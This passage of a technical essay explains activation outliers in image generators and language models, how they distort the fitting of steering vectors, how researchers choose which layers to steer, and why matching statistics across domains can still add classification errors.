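Adding a single value of 100 to 999 values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 raises the standard deviation to about 3.3. Dividing by it, as a normalisation layer does, then shrinks the ordinary values to about 0.3 times their original size. In general, one value of size $s$ among $n$ ordinary ones raises the standard deviation from 1 to about $\sqrt{1+s^2/n}$. The mean is less sensitive, moving only from 0 to 0.1 in this example, but it also shifts substantially when outliers reach the thousands, as they do in many language models.

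Image generators and language models both learn to produce extreme activations during training, apparently because a single large value can control the strength of all the others. When computing averages for steering, the simplest precaution is to exclude the first token of each text and any other token with an extreme norm. The arithmetic behind this precaution is solid, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much it improves steered text.

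### Droplets in StyleGAN

StyleGAN, an image generator from Nvidia, is best known for realistic faces. It applies AdaIN throughout the network, with styles computed from random numbers instead of a painting. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) investigated blobs like water droplets that appeared in most of StyleGAN's pictures. Even when the finished picture looked clean, the blob was present in the activations, in every channel from a resolution of 64 by 64 upwards. The blobs were odd because StyleGAN trains against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones and should have detected them.

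Karras and colleagues explain them like this:

1. Because AdaIN treats each channel separately, it erases differences between them, such as one being ten times as strong as another.
2. A small, very bright spot in a channel raises the channel's standard deviation, as the value of 100 did above.
3. AdaIN divides the whole channel by this larger number, so everything outside the spot gets weaker.
4. The height of the spot therefore sets the strength of the rest of the channel, in spite of the normalisation.

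The same arithmetic may explain why the blobs got stronger at higher resolutions. To halve the other values in a 64 by 64 channel, a spike at one position has to be about 110 times the ordinary standard deviation, compared with about 1,800 times in a 1,024 by 1,024 channel.

When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared completely, so normalisation is clearly involved. They hypothesise that the droplets exist to carry information about signal strength past the normalisation. Rare failures support this hypothesis. The droplet was missing in perhaps 0.1% of pictures, and those pictures were badly corrupted, which makes sense if later layers depended on the rescaling.

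Simply deleting the normalisation has a cost. A style can amplify a channel tenfold or more, and if nothing counteracts this, users can no longer combine one style for the coarse features of a picture with another for the fine ones. Karras and colleagues replaced it with demodulation, which divides by the standard deviation the output should have, instead of the one it actually has. Let $w_{ijk}$ be the weight from input channel $i$ to output channel $j$ at filter position $k$, and let $s_i$ be the factor by which the style scales channel $i$. Then

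$$w'_{ijk}=s_i\,w_{ijk},\qquad w''_{ijk}=\frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k}(w'_{ijk})^2+\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the inputs are independent and have standard deviation 1, the square root is the standard deviation of the output, and dividing by it brings the output back to 1. For example, with weights of 3 and 4 and style factors of 2 and 1, the scaled weights are 6 and 4, the expected standard deviation is √52 ≈ 7.2, and the final weights are 0.83 and 0.55. The divisor depends only on the weights and the style, so a spike in the picture can't change it.

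Demodulation also removed the droplets, and users kept control over the styles. On faces, the FID (a distance between the features of generated and real pictures, where lower is better) went from 4.40 to 4.39. Path length, which measures how abruptly a picture changes when its random input changes smoothly, fell from 212.1 to 175.4. On cars, the FID improved from 3.27 to 3.04 and path length fell from 1,484.5 to 862.4. The FID on faces barely changed even though such a visible fault had disappeared. The FID compares only the means and covariances of features, so it is itself a matched-statistics score.

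### Why Gram matrices work on VGG and fail on ResNet

Extreme values also cause problems in the network that measures style. ResNet recognises objects better than VGG, but the Gatys method produces worse pictures with it. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) changed one part of the network after another and found that the main cause was the residual connections. These add each block's input to its output, as in the layers of a transformer.

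They started from a ResNet-50 with random weights, which failed to transfer style at all. Removing the residual connections brought it close to a VGG with random weights. Smaller filters, simpler blocks and pooling layers brought it a little closer. When they then put residual connections into this VGG-like network, the gains vanished and it produced the worst pictures of all. They judged these pictures by eye, but the fault went away and came back with the connections, which is good evidence that the connections cause it. (Their random VGG gave usable styles, whereas Gatys and colleagues could not synthesise textures with random weights.)

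In the networks with residual connections, the largest activations grew from layer to layer until a few channels dominated. Wang, Li and Vasconcelos attribute this to the order of operations in ResNet, which adds a block's output to its input and then sets negative values to zero. The next block therefore never starts from negative values. Any positive update makes an existing peak higher, and only a large negative update can remove it. They suggest that a block often can't produce such an update in one channel without producing large positive ones elsewhere.

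Peaks heavily distort a Gram loss because it depends on the fourth power of the activations. If a channel is 100 times as strong as another, its Gram entry is 10,000 times as large, and the same percentage error in it adds 100 million times as much to the loss. Optimizing the pixels then almost entirely corrects errors in a few peaks and does little to match the rest of the style.

As a remedy, they passed the activations through a softmax before computing the losses, leaving the network unchanged. A softmax replaces each activation $F$ with $e^F$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials. In a user study, participants saw pairs of pictures and chose the one closer to the style image. Participants preferred the softmax version 83.0% of the time for a trained ResNet, but only 51.7% of the time for a trained VGG, which has few peaks to begin with. They also chose the softmax ResNet over the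 ordinary VGG 66.7% of the time.

The softmax remedy works, but it may not work by flattening peaks. A softmax can sharpen them: activations of 1 and 10 differ by a factor of 10 before the softmax and by a factor of about 8,100 after it. The evidence for flattening is a rise in entropy, a measure of how evenly the activations are spread. However, the entropy formula applies a second softmax, and it gives a high value whenever all the numbers are small, which they always are after the first softmax. Multiplying by a constant below 0.1 also helped, according to the paper. If this means scaling the activations alone, it leaves the ratios between them unchanged and mainly alters the balance between the style and content losses.

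### Massive activations and residual sinks

Transformers have two kinds of outliers. Massive activations are enormous values in a few channels of a few tokens, especially the first token of a text. Residual sinks are channels that are much larger than the others on almost every token. In Qwen3-235B, two channels of the first token exceed 1,000, and one of those channels is also unusually large on most other tokens.

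The explanation from ResNet doesn't apply to language models, because the residual stream can take both signs and a later layer can cancel a peak by adding its opposite. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found this cancellation when they traced massive activations through Llama 2 7B. The feed-forward part of layer 2 adds the activations, they stay almost constant through the middle of the network, and layer 31 of 32 removes them. Almost any layer a researcher might choose for steering therefore contains them.

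In an affected channel, the output of that early feed-forward layer is roughly $\lambda(s\cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the token's normalised activation vector, $s$ is a direction shared by all the affected channels, and $\lambda$ is a large constant. Doubling $s\cdot h$ therefore quadruples the output. The first token can only attend to itself, so attention acts on it as a fixed linear map that turns almost any token towards $s$. In all seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks also produce them, because they mostly attend to themselves in early layers.

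These tokens also tend to be attention sinks: other tokens attend to them heavily, regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds sinks at the first token, punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of".

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, propose that outliers in language models serve the same function as the droplets in StyleGAN, and they cite the StyleGAN work as a precedent. Language models usually use RMSNorm, a version of layer normalisation that divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates without subtracting the mean. Suppose a vector has 2,047 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100. The root mean square is 2.4, so the ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.41. The one large coordinate rescales the whole token, much as a droplet at one position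 in StyleGAN rescales its whole channel.

The outlier has little direct effect on the next layer because the learned scale applied after the division shrinks it. That scale is close to 1 for most coordinates, but in one of Qiu and colleagues' models it was as low as 0.004 for the residual sink. In the example, a scale of 0.004 would reduce the outlier's normalised value from 41 to 0.16, less than half the size of an ordinary coordinate.

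### Does a language model need its outliers?

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by training many variants of a 2-billion-parameter model. The final loss in the table is the average prediction error, so lower is better.

| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 100 | Training diverged | Training diverged |
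| Normalisation layers replaced by a fixed curve | 73 | 2.216 |
| Learned gate in attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Learned gates in attention and after normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |

The gates multiply activations by learned factors between 0 and 1, so the model can rescale them directly. They are the closest counterpart to demodulation, and they reduced the outliers while slightly improving the loss. This is the best evidence that the model uses the outliers for rescaling. Gating had an even larger effect in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), where the largest coordinate in Pythia-410M, a small research model, fell from 17,536 to 378.

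The fixed curve in the table squashes each coordinate on its own, so no coordinate can rescale the others. Outliers almost vanished, but the loss got much worse. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried the same replacement in a model with 7 billion parameters and lost nothing. Their table gives perplexity instead of loss:

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before each block (the usual design) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
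| Before and after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| After each block, and before it only for the parts that decide where to attend | 92 | 10.0 |
| Replaced by a fixed curve | 153 | 10.0 |

The two results may differ because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Qiu and colleagues normally used 0.0043, but their fixed-curve model trained stably only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 throughout. Perhaps outliers mainly help a model train stably with large steps, though the models also differ in other ways.

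Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that models need their outliers. Vemula split the residual stream of small models into a working stream and a protected one, from which the model reads its answer. An outlier channel still formed in the protected stream. At 290 million parameters, its average size was 7.0 times that of the median channel, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. But normalising the parts that determine where the model attends lowered the ratio to 6.8 and left perplexity about the same. The outlier's persistence in a separate stream therefore doesn't show that models need outliers.

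Both sides agree that the normalisation design affects how large the outliers get, so anyone who steers a new model has to check for them. A model can have one kind of outlier without the other. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has residual sinks but no massive activations. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, is only 38.5, but one of its channels is an outlier on every token.

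### What to leave out when fitting a steering vector

Suppose one channel of the first token has the value 1,000, and a steering method averages each text's activations over all its tokens. The first token then adds 20 to that channel's average in a text of 50 tokens, and 10 in a text of 100. If the texts with the behaviour have 50 tokens and those without it have 100, the difference of means in that channel includes 10 units that reflect only length. Linear-AcT also rescales each channel, and length would distort that too, because the spread of this channel would mostly reflect how much the texts vary in length.

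Leaving out the first token prevents this. It discards no information about the behaviour if the text begins with a start marker, a special token that many models put before every text. In these models, a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the marker's activations are the same in every text.

When fitting the clustered maps and the difference of means, Makarov drops the first position of each text and any position whose norm is more than ten times the median of its batch. The second rule removes punctuation and other tokens with massive activations. During generation, Makarov steers every position.

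The start marker should still stay in the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) finds that Gemma-2-2B has massive activations only when the marker is present, and that every Gemma model tested predicts text worse without it. If a vector were fitted without the marker, the model would be in a different state during fitting than during steering.

Methods that read only the last token mostly avoid the problem. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured last-token norms on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In the four main models, the standard deviation of these norms was at most 8.5% of their mean from the fourth layer on. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that norms vary much more when all the tokens of a prompt are pooled, but that the norms of generated tokens are fairly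 uniform in most chat models. Gemma is an exception, with norms that vary more in many layers.

Steering the first token is mostly harmless once its massive activations have formed. If two of its channels are at 1,000, its activation vector has a length of about 1,400, and adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 10 turns it by 0.4 degrees. The same steering vector would turn an ordinary token's activation vector, with a length of 45, by 12 degrees. Steering the first token before the massive activations form is riskier. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one channel of the first token controls whether they appear. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing this channel from 8.81 to −7.5 or below removed them and cut the first token's share of attention in the following layer from 89% to about 46%. A steering vector with a large component in that channel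 could accidentally remove them too. Contrastive activation addition avoids this by steering only the tokens after the user's prompt.

Dropping tokens does nothing about residual sinks, because they affect almost every token. A sink with the same value everywhere would cancel in the difference of means, but the value varies, and even a small percentage change in a large value can be large. In the RMSNorm example, a steering vector that adds 20 to the outlier channel raises the root mean square from 2.4 to 2.8. This weakens all the other coordinates by 14%, including the rest of the steering vector. Setting the steering vector to zero in that channel would avoid this side effect.

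However, a channel's size alone isn't a good reason to remove it. Roh and colleagues report in *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) that steering only selected high-magnitude channels worked better than steering all of them, both for adapting a model to a subject area and for jailbreaking. The channels they selected respond to particular content, such as numerical patterns or technical terms, whereas a residual sink is large whatever the text is about.

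Another option is to keep all the tokens and use an average that resists outliers. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Distances aren't squared, so a few extreme tokens have little effect on it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with the ordinary mean in 19 models. The two agreed closely in 15 of them. The other four were two image models and two language models that encode text rather than generate it. In these, outlier tokens made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long. In three of the four, they also turned it well away from the typical token, with cosines between 0.29 and 0.72. Comparing the two averages is therefore a quick way to check whether outliers distort a model's mean.

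Robust averages can also make a steering vector worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) mixes examples of a second behaviour into the data for a steering vector and uses a robust mean to try to filter them out. This often helped somewhat. But in one case where the two behaviours pointed in similar directions, the method treated the good examples as outliers and moved the vector further towards the unwanted behaviour. Dropping tokens by position and norm is safer in this respect, because it doesn't depend on guessing which examples belong.

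### Evidence from steering experiments

A direct test would fit the same steering vector with and without the extreme tokens and compare the resulting text. No one seems to have published such a comparison. The closest work is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which studied 25 models and in some experiments used differences of means to change a word's grammatical form, for instance from past tense to "-ing".

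In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions accounted for over 90% of the variance. This coincided with outlier activations, which reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Very few extreme tokens are needed for this effect. If 1 token in 100 has the value 8,000 in one channel, and the other 1,535 channels each have variance 1, that channel accounts for 99.8% of the total variance. Methods that rank directions by how much they vary, such as the contrastive covariance steering of Xenos and colleagues, would be especially vulnerable if such tokens were left in.

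The difference between the models may come from the start marker. Li and Subramani recorded activations at words in complete sentences. Llama puts a marker before the text, so none of these words is the first token. Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia normally add no marker, so the word at the start of a sentence takes the first position and gets the massive activations. Llama 3 8B can produce them too, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that nearly every token in that model does so when placed first.

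Li and Subramani report in their abstract that steering worked less well in layers where a few directions dominate, which would suggest that outliers weaken it. Their detailed results are less clear. Steering worked well in most models, and the one exception they describe is DeBERTa-v3-Large, where it suddenly got worse about three quarters of the way through the network. But DeBERTa is among the models without the collapse in the middle layers. They also measured success with a classifier applied to the steered activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether outliers change the text a steered model writes.

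## Which layer should be changed?

The best layer depends on what you want to change. In image networks, early layers hold colours and fine texture, while later layers hold larger patterns. Language models have no such simple order. A concept can be easy to detect at a layer where changing it has little effect. Rules from 2025 and 2026 for picking layers in advance beat random choice by only a few percentage points on average. Trying several layers on held-out examples takes longer but is still safer.

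### Depth and size in images

Gatys and colleagues compared layers by matching the Gram matrix of the shallowest layer first, then adding deeper layers one at a time. Matching only the shallowest layer reproduced the painting's colours and grain but little of its structure. Each deeper layer added larger pieces of the painting's pattern, because its filters cover more of the picture.

The choice of content layer matters in a similar way. Taking the photograph's activations from an early layer preserved nearly every detail, and the painting's texture looked as if it lay on top of the photograph. With a deeper layer, outlines and colours could change to suit the style while the scene stayed recognisable.

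The exact weighting of the layers seems to matter less. The Gatys method takes style from five of the 16 convolutional layers. In *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Novak and Nikulin (2016) judged pictures by eye throughout, and found those made with all 16 layers consistently better. They also tried giving each layer twice the style weight of the next deeper one, and reversed the weighting for content. The shallowest layer then had 32,768 times the style weight of the deepest, yet the pictures often looked barely different. Recording which features of neighbouring layers occur together helped more, often considerably, but pairing layers far apart in depth gave poor results.

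An image generator works in the opposite direction, from a tiny grid to a full picture, so its first layers control the largest features. In the original StyleGAN paper, Karras and colleagues took the styles for some layers from one face and the rest from another. Styles at 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 resolution carried over pose, face shape and glasses. Those at 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 carried over smaller facial features, and those from 64 by 64 upwards mainly colours and fine detail. A layer's effect therefore depends on how much of the picture one position covers, more than on the layer's number.

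Li, Fang and colleagues deliberately apply whitening and colouring transfer from the deepest layer to the shallowest. They transfer the style at the deepest of five layers, turn the result back into a picture, feed that picture into the network again, and repeat one level shallower until they reach the first. The deep layers set the large patterns, and the shallow ones then correct colour and texture. The reverse order works less well because later changes to the deep layers spoil fine detail already in place.

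### Where two domains differ

Domain adaptation researchers chose different layers because they made different assumptions about where domains differ. Long and colleagues, who introduced deep adaptation networks in 2015, assumed that early layers detect edges and textures useful for any picture, and that later layers become specific to the training task and data. They started from a trained network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, froze the first three layers, fine-tuned the next two, and used MMD to match the source and target distributions only in the last three.

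AdaBN (2016) instead recomputes the batch normalisation statistics on the target domain at every layer. It assumes that the weights hold knowledge about the task, while the domain appears as a shift and a change of scale in each channel, at any depth. There was some evidence for this, because a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the means and variances of a single batch which of two image collections the batch came from.

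The right layer to change depends on how the two sets of images differ. If one camera tints every picture blue, a correction near the input removes the cause, so the later layers receive normal input again. If two collections have the same colours but show cars from different angles, the shallow statistics may already match.

By analogy, adding a steering vector at one layer assumes that a behaviour has a main location, while Linear-AcT changes every layer, as AdaBN does. But the fine-to-coarse order of layers in a convolutional network has no obvious equivalent in a transformer, where attention can reach distant tokens from the first layer. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48, far earlier than the layers Konen and colleagues used for style.

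### Reading a concept and changing it

Steering works only if later layers respond to the direction being changed. The layer where a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detects the concept best is a natural choice, but it may not be the best layer to steer. A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, even one that later layers ignore. If one coordinate recorded sentiment perfectly and no later layer used it, a probe would score 100% there, but steering along it would do nothing.

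In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared reading and editing in diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps. MDLM and SEDD are two such models with the same architecture and training data but different training objectives. Zhou and colleagues steered sentiment through features of a sparse autoencoder instead of adding a difference of means. They measured how much the share of positive texts differed between the strongest pushes in opposite directions.

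| Model | Layers | Probe accuracy | Change in share of positive texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 5–7 | 82.7–84.0% | 74.2 points |
| MDLM | 9–11 | 84.0–84.4% | 59.8 points |
| SEDD | 5–7 | 78.6–81.3% | 38.8 points |
| SEDD | 8–10 | 81.8–82.4% | 90.8 points |

In MDLM, the later layers are slightly easier to read but harder to steer, while in SEDD they are easier to both read and steer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an early edit gets stronger as it passes through the remaining layers, but an early edit in SEDD passes through just as many layers and works less well than a later one. They also suggest the training objective as a cause, which is plausible, but with only one model per objective, any other difference between the training runs could be responsible.

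The gap in MDLM may also partly reflect a difference in steering strength. Perplexity reached 51 when Zhou and colleagues steered layers 5 to 7 but only 43 for layers 9 to 11, so the same setting probably steered the earlier layers more strongly. They also see hints of a gap in LLaDA, a larger model, but its best layer for steering, layer 26, has a probe accuracy of 98.0%, close to the maximum of 98.1%.

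Diffusion language models can show something like the coarse-to-fine order of image generation, but across generation steps instead of layers. In MDLM, the features for topic reached half their final growth after 2% of the steps, and those for sentiment after 23%. Concentrating the steering on the steps where an attribute was forming controlled it about as well as steering constantly, and lowered average perplexity from 86.3 to 59.7. The order isn't universal, since in DREAM all the attributes formed in the last quarter of the process.

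In ordinary language models, the layer where a probe scores best can be a poor layer to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used prompts with one-word answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", and measured how much steering raised the probability of a chosen answer in Gemma-2-2B. Probes scored above 93% at every layer. For sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the probe's choice worked nearly as well as the best layer, raising the probability by 0.113 compared with 0.130.

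The 93% is less impressive than it sounds, because the chosen answer for sequences, "November", was correct for only 10 of the 433 prompts. If the probe's task was to pick out these ten, as Billa's explanation suggests, always guessing "not November" would score 97.7%. In a more convincing test, Billa trained a small network to name the exact answer from the whole vocabulary. For sequences, it was right more than 90% of the time at layer 5, although steering had no effect even at the middle layer. But this network may have done more than read out answers the model had already computed, since it scored 100% on geography while the model itself answered 60% of the prompts correctly.

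### Using the model's own output layer

Billa's alternative is to replace the trained probe with the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last activations into words. The resulting linear accessibility profile takes three steps:

1. Run the prompts through the model and record the activations at every layer.
2. Apply the final normalisation and output matrix to each layer's activations, as if the model ended there.
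3. Count how often the top word is the correct answer, and steer at the layer with the highest share.

For arithmetic, this share is 0.4% at layer 20, rises to 68.6% at layer 23 and falls to 64.3% at layer 24. Layer 23 is also the best layer to steer. The table compares the rule with an exhaustive search and with always steering the second-to-last layer.

| Concept | Best layer | Layer with highest accessibility | Last layer but one |
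|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | +0.350 | +0.350 | +0.350 |
| Word changes | +0.244 | +0.243 | +0.243 |
| Analogies | +0.149 | +0.149 | +0.149 |
| Arithmetic | +0.130 | +0.130 | +0.120 |
| Geography | +0.084 | +0.084 | +0.066 |

The rule nearly always finds the best layer, but the fixed choice of layer does almost as well. The results exclude the final layer, where the readings are unreliable. When that layer is included, the rule picks it for geography and gets 0.1% of the possible effect.

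Late layers probably work best here because each answer is a single word. Near the end of the network, a vector can raise that word's score almost directly, as Yuan and Vlachos's vector did for the label "contradiction". It's less clear how to apply the rule to a tone or a writing style, which has no single correct next word.

Accessibility may be more useful for deciding whether to try steering at all. Across 23 or 24 pairs of opposites, such as "metal" and "wood", peak accessibility correlated with the largest steering effect in five models, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Many pairs scored near zero on both measures, which inflates these figures. Among pairs with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and at least 0.84 in the other three. Steering can still fail when a concept is readable. For odd and even numbers, accessibility peaked at 27%,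 but steering moved the probability by less than 0.01 because the vector pointed at unrelated words.

### Using the spread of the examples

Other rules use only the examples that produced the steering vector. LayerNavigator (2025) adds together two scores, one for how well the steering direction separates the two sets of activations and one for how closely the differences between paired texts point along it. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the spread of those differences. It standardises each coordinate so that outlier channels don't dominate, then subtracts the two activations in each pair. It treats the differences as points and connects them all with the shortest possible network of straight lines. It then applies the steering vector at the layer where this network is longest.

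For example, the differences (1, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 2) can be connected by two links of length 2, so the score is 4. Shifting all three points by the same vector doesn't change the score, while doubling their distances from their average doubles it. If every pair differed by the same vector, the score would be zero, even though a single steering vector would describe every pair's difference perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more variation between pairs raises their score and lowers LayerNavigator's separation score. This explains why the rules give different results, but not why a longer network should indicate a better layer.

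They tested the rules on yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness, steering one, two or three layers of five models. Against LayerNavigator, TopoSteer won seven of the 15 comparisons, lost seven and tied one. A variant that scales every difference to length 1 won ten and lost four. It ignores how long the differences are, although the argument for TopoSteer is that their lengths contain useful information. Averaging the results over the three numbers of layers gives these probabilities of an answer that matches the trait:

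| How the layers were chosen | All five models | Without Qwen-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| Separation score alone | 77.1% | 81.6% |
| At random | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| TopoSteer | 78.9% | 83.1% |
| TopoSteer, differences scaled to length 1 | 81.5% | 82.8% |

With Qwen-3B left out of the comparison, randomly chosen layers achieve most of the gain, and every selection rule scores within two points of them. On Qwen-3B, the scaled variant is far ahead. In the case Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail, the scaled variant selected the last three layers and reached 84.9%, while LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. At the end of the network, a fixed vector shifts the balance between "Yes" and "No" by a similar amount for every question. The gain may therefore come partly from correcting a general bias towards one answer,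 which has little to do with the trait.

### Different layers for different inputs

All these rules choose one set of layers per task. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, asked whether each input needs its own set. On similar yes/no questions, they tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers for every test input and used the correct answer to pick the best one.

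The practical method, W2S-Multi, doesn't have access to the correct answer. A small network ranks the layers based on the prompt's text, and a classifier predicts whether "Yes" or "No" matches the trait. The method then adds steering vectors one layer at a time, in ranked order, until doing so no longer makes the predicted answer more likely. The table shows the average gain with three layers, in percentage points, on inputs where the model initially gave the correct answer a probability below 99%.

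| Choice of three layers | Llama-3-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same for all inputs | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest average effect on the test inputs, same for all | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| W2S-Multi ranking, separate for each input | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Best set for each input, using the answer | 32.5 | 21.7 |

A fixed set of layers can do better than the second row, which Nelwan and Wicaksono treat as the upper limit, because the method behind that row picks layers by their separate effects and never tests them together. LayerNavigator's fixed set beat it on three of the six Llama tasks. The advantage of choosing layers for each input is clear on Llama but could be due to chance on Aya, where some tasks had as few as eight usable inputs.

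Choosing layers per input may also work largely by choosing which answer to push towards. On Llama, steering a fixed set of layers made the model worse on questions whose correct answer was "No" but roughly 10 to 19 points better on those whose answer was "Yes". Picking suitable layers for each question avoids this harm, but reversing the vector when the classifier predicts "No" might avoid it too. The classifier was wrong on only 3.4% of the test inputs, so its predictions could be used directly as answers to these questions.

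Steering more layers is partly a way of steering more strongly. Steering vectors from neighbouring layers were often similar, with cosine similarities of up to 0.92. The exhaustive search had to choose three layers, but two were enough. In a third of its choices on Llama and 61% on Aya, one of the three was a layer at the very start of the network, where steering did almost nothing.

In Nguyen and colleagues' own comparison, W2S-Multi averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for standard TopoSteer, but it took about twice as long to run and needs labelled training examples. The scaled version of TopoSteer reached 81.5% without labelled examples, though W2S-Multi leads it by 1.6 points if Qwen-3B is left out.

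### Editing several layers in order

Linear-AcT fits its maps in layer order because each edit changes the statistics of later layers. Suppose the source texts have a mean of 0 at one layer and the target texts a mean of 2, and the next layer multiplies everything by 1.5. Without edits, the means at the second layer are 0 and 3. Fitting both edits at once would therefore add 2 at the first layer and 3 at the second. But the first edit already raises the source mean at the second layer to 3, so the second edit raises it to 6, twice the target.

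Fitting the layers in order avoids this. After the first edit, one runs the source texts again, finds that their mean at the second layer is already 3, and adds nothing there. Whitening and colouring transfer also works this way, measuring the partly stylised picture again at each level and comparing it with the untouched painting.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared the two procedures for reducing toxic text. The table gives the share of toxic continuations and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia, first when all the maps are fitted at once and then when they are fitted in order.

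| Model and part edited | Map | Toxicity, at once | Toxicity, in order | Perplexity, at once | Perplexity, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, attention | Mean shift | 1.12% | 1.06% | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B, attention | Linear-AcT | 0.97% | 0.90% | 14.04 | 14.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, normalisation | Mean shift | 0.62% | 0.54% | 14.11 | 14.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, normalisation | Linear-AcT | 0.65% | 0.56% | 14.54 | 14.79 |
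| Llama-3-8B, attention | Mean shift | 1.40% | 1.38% | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, attention | Linear-AcT | 1.38% | 1.35% | 9.38 | 9.56 |

Fitting the maps in order lowers toxicity in all six rows, but the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. A second toxicity measure improves in five rows and gets slightly worse in the last. Perplexity rises in every row, so the maps fitted in order may just be steering slightly more strongly.

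This is the opposite of what happens in the example, where fitting everything at once pushes too hard. One reason may be that Rodríguez and colleagues edit the outputs of attention and normalisation layers, which carry less of the earlier edits than the residual stream does. Another may be that their procedure, as they define it, passes both the source and the target texts through the earlier maps. In the example, this would move the target mean to 4 at the first layer and 6 at the second. The gap to the source would still be 3, and the second edit would still count the same difference twice. Real layers aren't linear, so refitting does change the maps, but the remaining gap is guaranteed to be the right one to close only if the target is left unedited.

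Nguyen and colleagues also tried recomputing their vectors after each edit. For standard TopoSteer, this scored lower than steering all the layers at once in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by less than a point. They too steered both sides of each pair when recomputing the difference. They added layers in order of score instead of depth, so a later edit at a shallow layer could change the statistics behind a vector they had already fitted at a deeper one.

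## Why can matched statistics still give wrong answers?

Statistics such as a mean or a covariance describe a set of examples as a whole, so two sets can match on all of them while individual examples are still misclassified. In domain adaptation this happens when the two domains contain the classes in different proportions, and a theorem from 2019 shows that perfect alignment then makes some errors unavoidable. Steering has no such theorem, but a vector that works on average can still have no effect on some inputs and push others the wrong way. How consistently the training pairs for a behaviour differ in one direction predicts fairly well whether that behaviour will respond to steering.

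### How matching the mean can add errors

Suppose a single channel separates two classes. Its values have a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.4 within each class, and a classifier puts its boundary at 0. The source has equal numbers of both classes, while 90% of the target belongs to the +1 class. Nothing else differs between the domains.

Without alignment, the classifier gets an example wrong only if its value lies more than 1, or 2.5 standard deviations, from its class centre in the direction of the boundary. That happens 0.6% of the time in either class, so the target error is 0.6%. Now match the means:

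1. The source mean is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.
2. The target mean is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8.
3. Subtracting 0.8 from every target value moves the class centres to −1.8 and 0.2.
4. The larger class now sits only half a standard deviation above the boundary, so 30.9% of it falls below. Almost nothing in the smaller class crosses.
5. The target error is 0.9 × 30.9% = 27.8%.

Matching more statistics doesn't help:

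| Statistics matched | Target error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Mean | 27.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 27.8% |
| Whole distribution | 40.0% |

Rescaling stretches the values around 0, so none of them changes sign and the error stays the same. Matching the sorted values puts half of the target on each side of the boundary, because half of the source is on each side. Only 10% of the target belongs on the lower side, so 40% of the target is misclassified.

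The same subtraction would be correct if the target had balanced classes and a different camera had raised every value by 0.8. The class centres would then be −0.2 and 1.8, the error without alignment would be 15.4%, and matching the means would reduce it to 0.6%. The target mean is 0.8 in both cases, so we can't tell from the mean alone whether to subtract it.

### A bound with a hidden term

The usual argument for aligning features rests on a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out a term for limited samples, it is

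$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+d+\lambda^*$$

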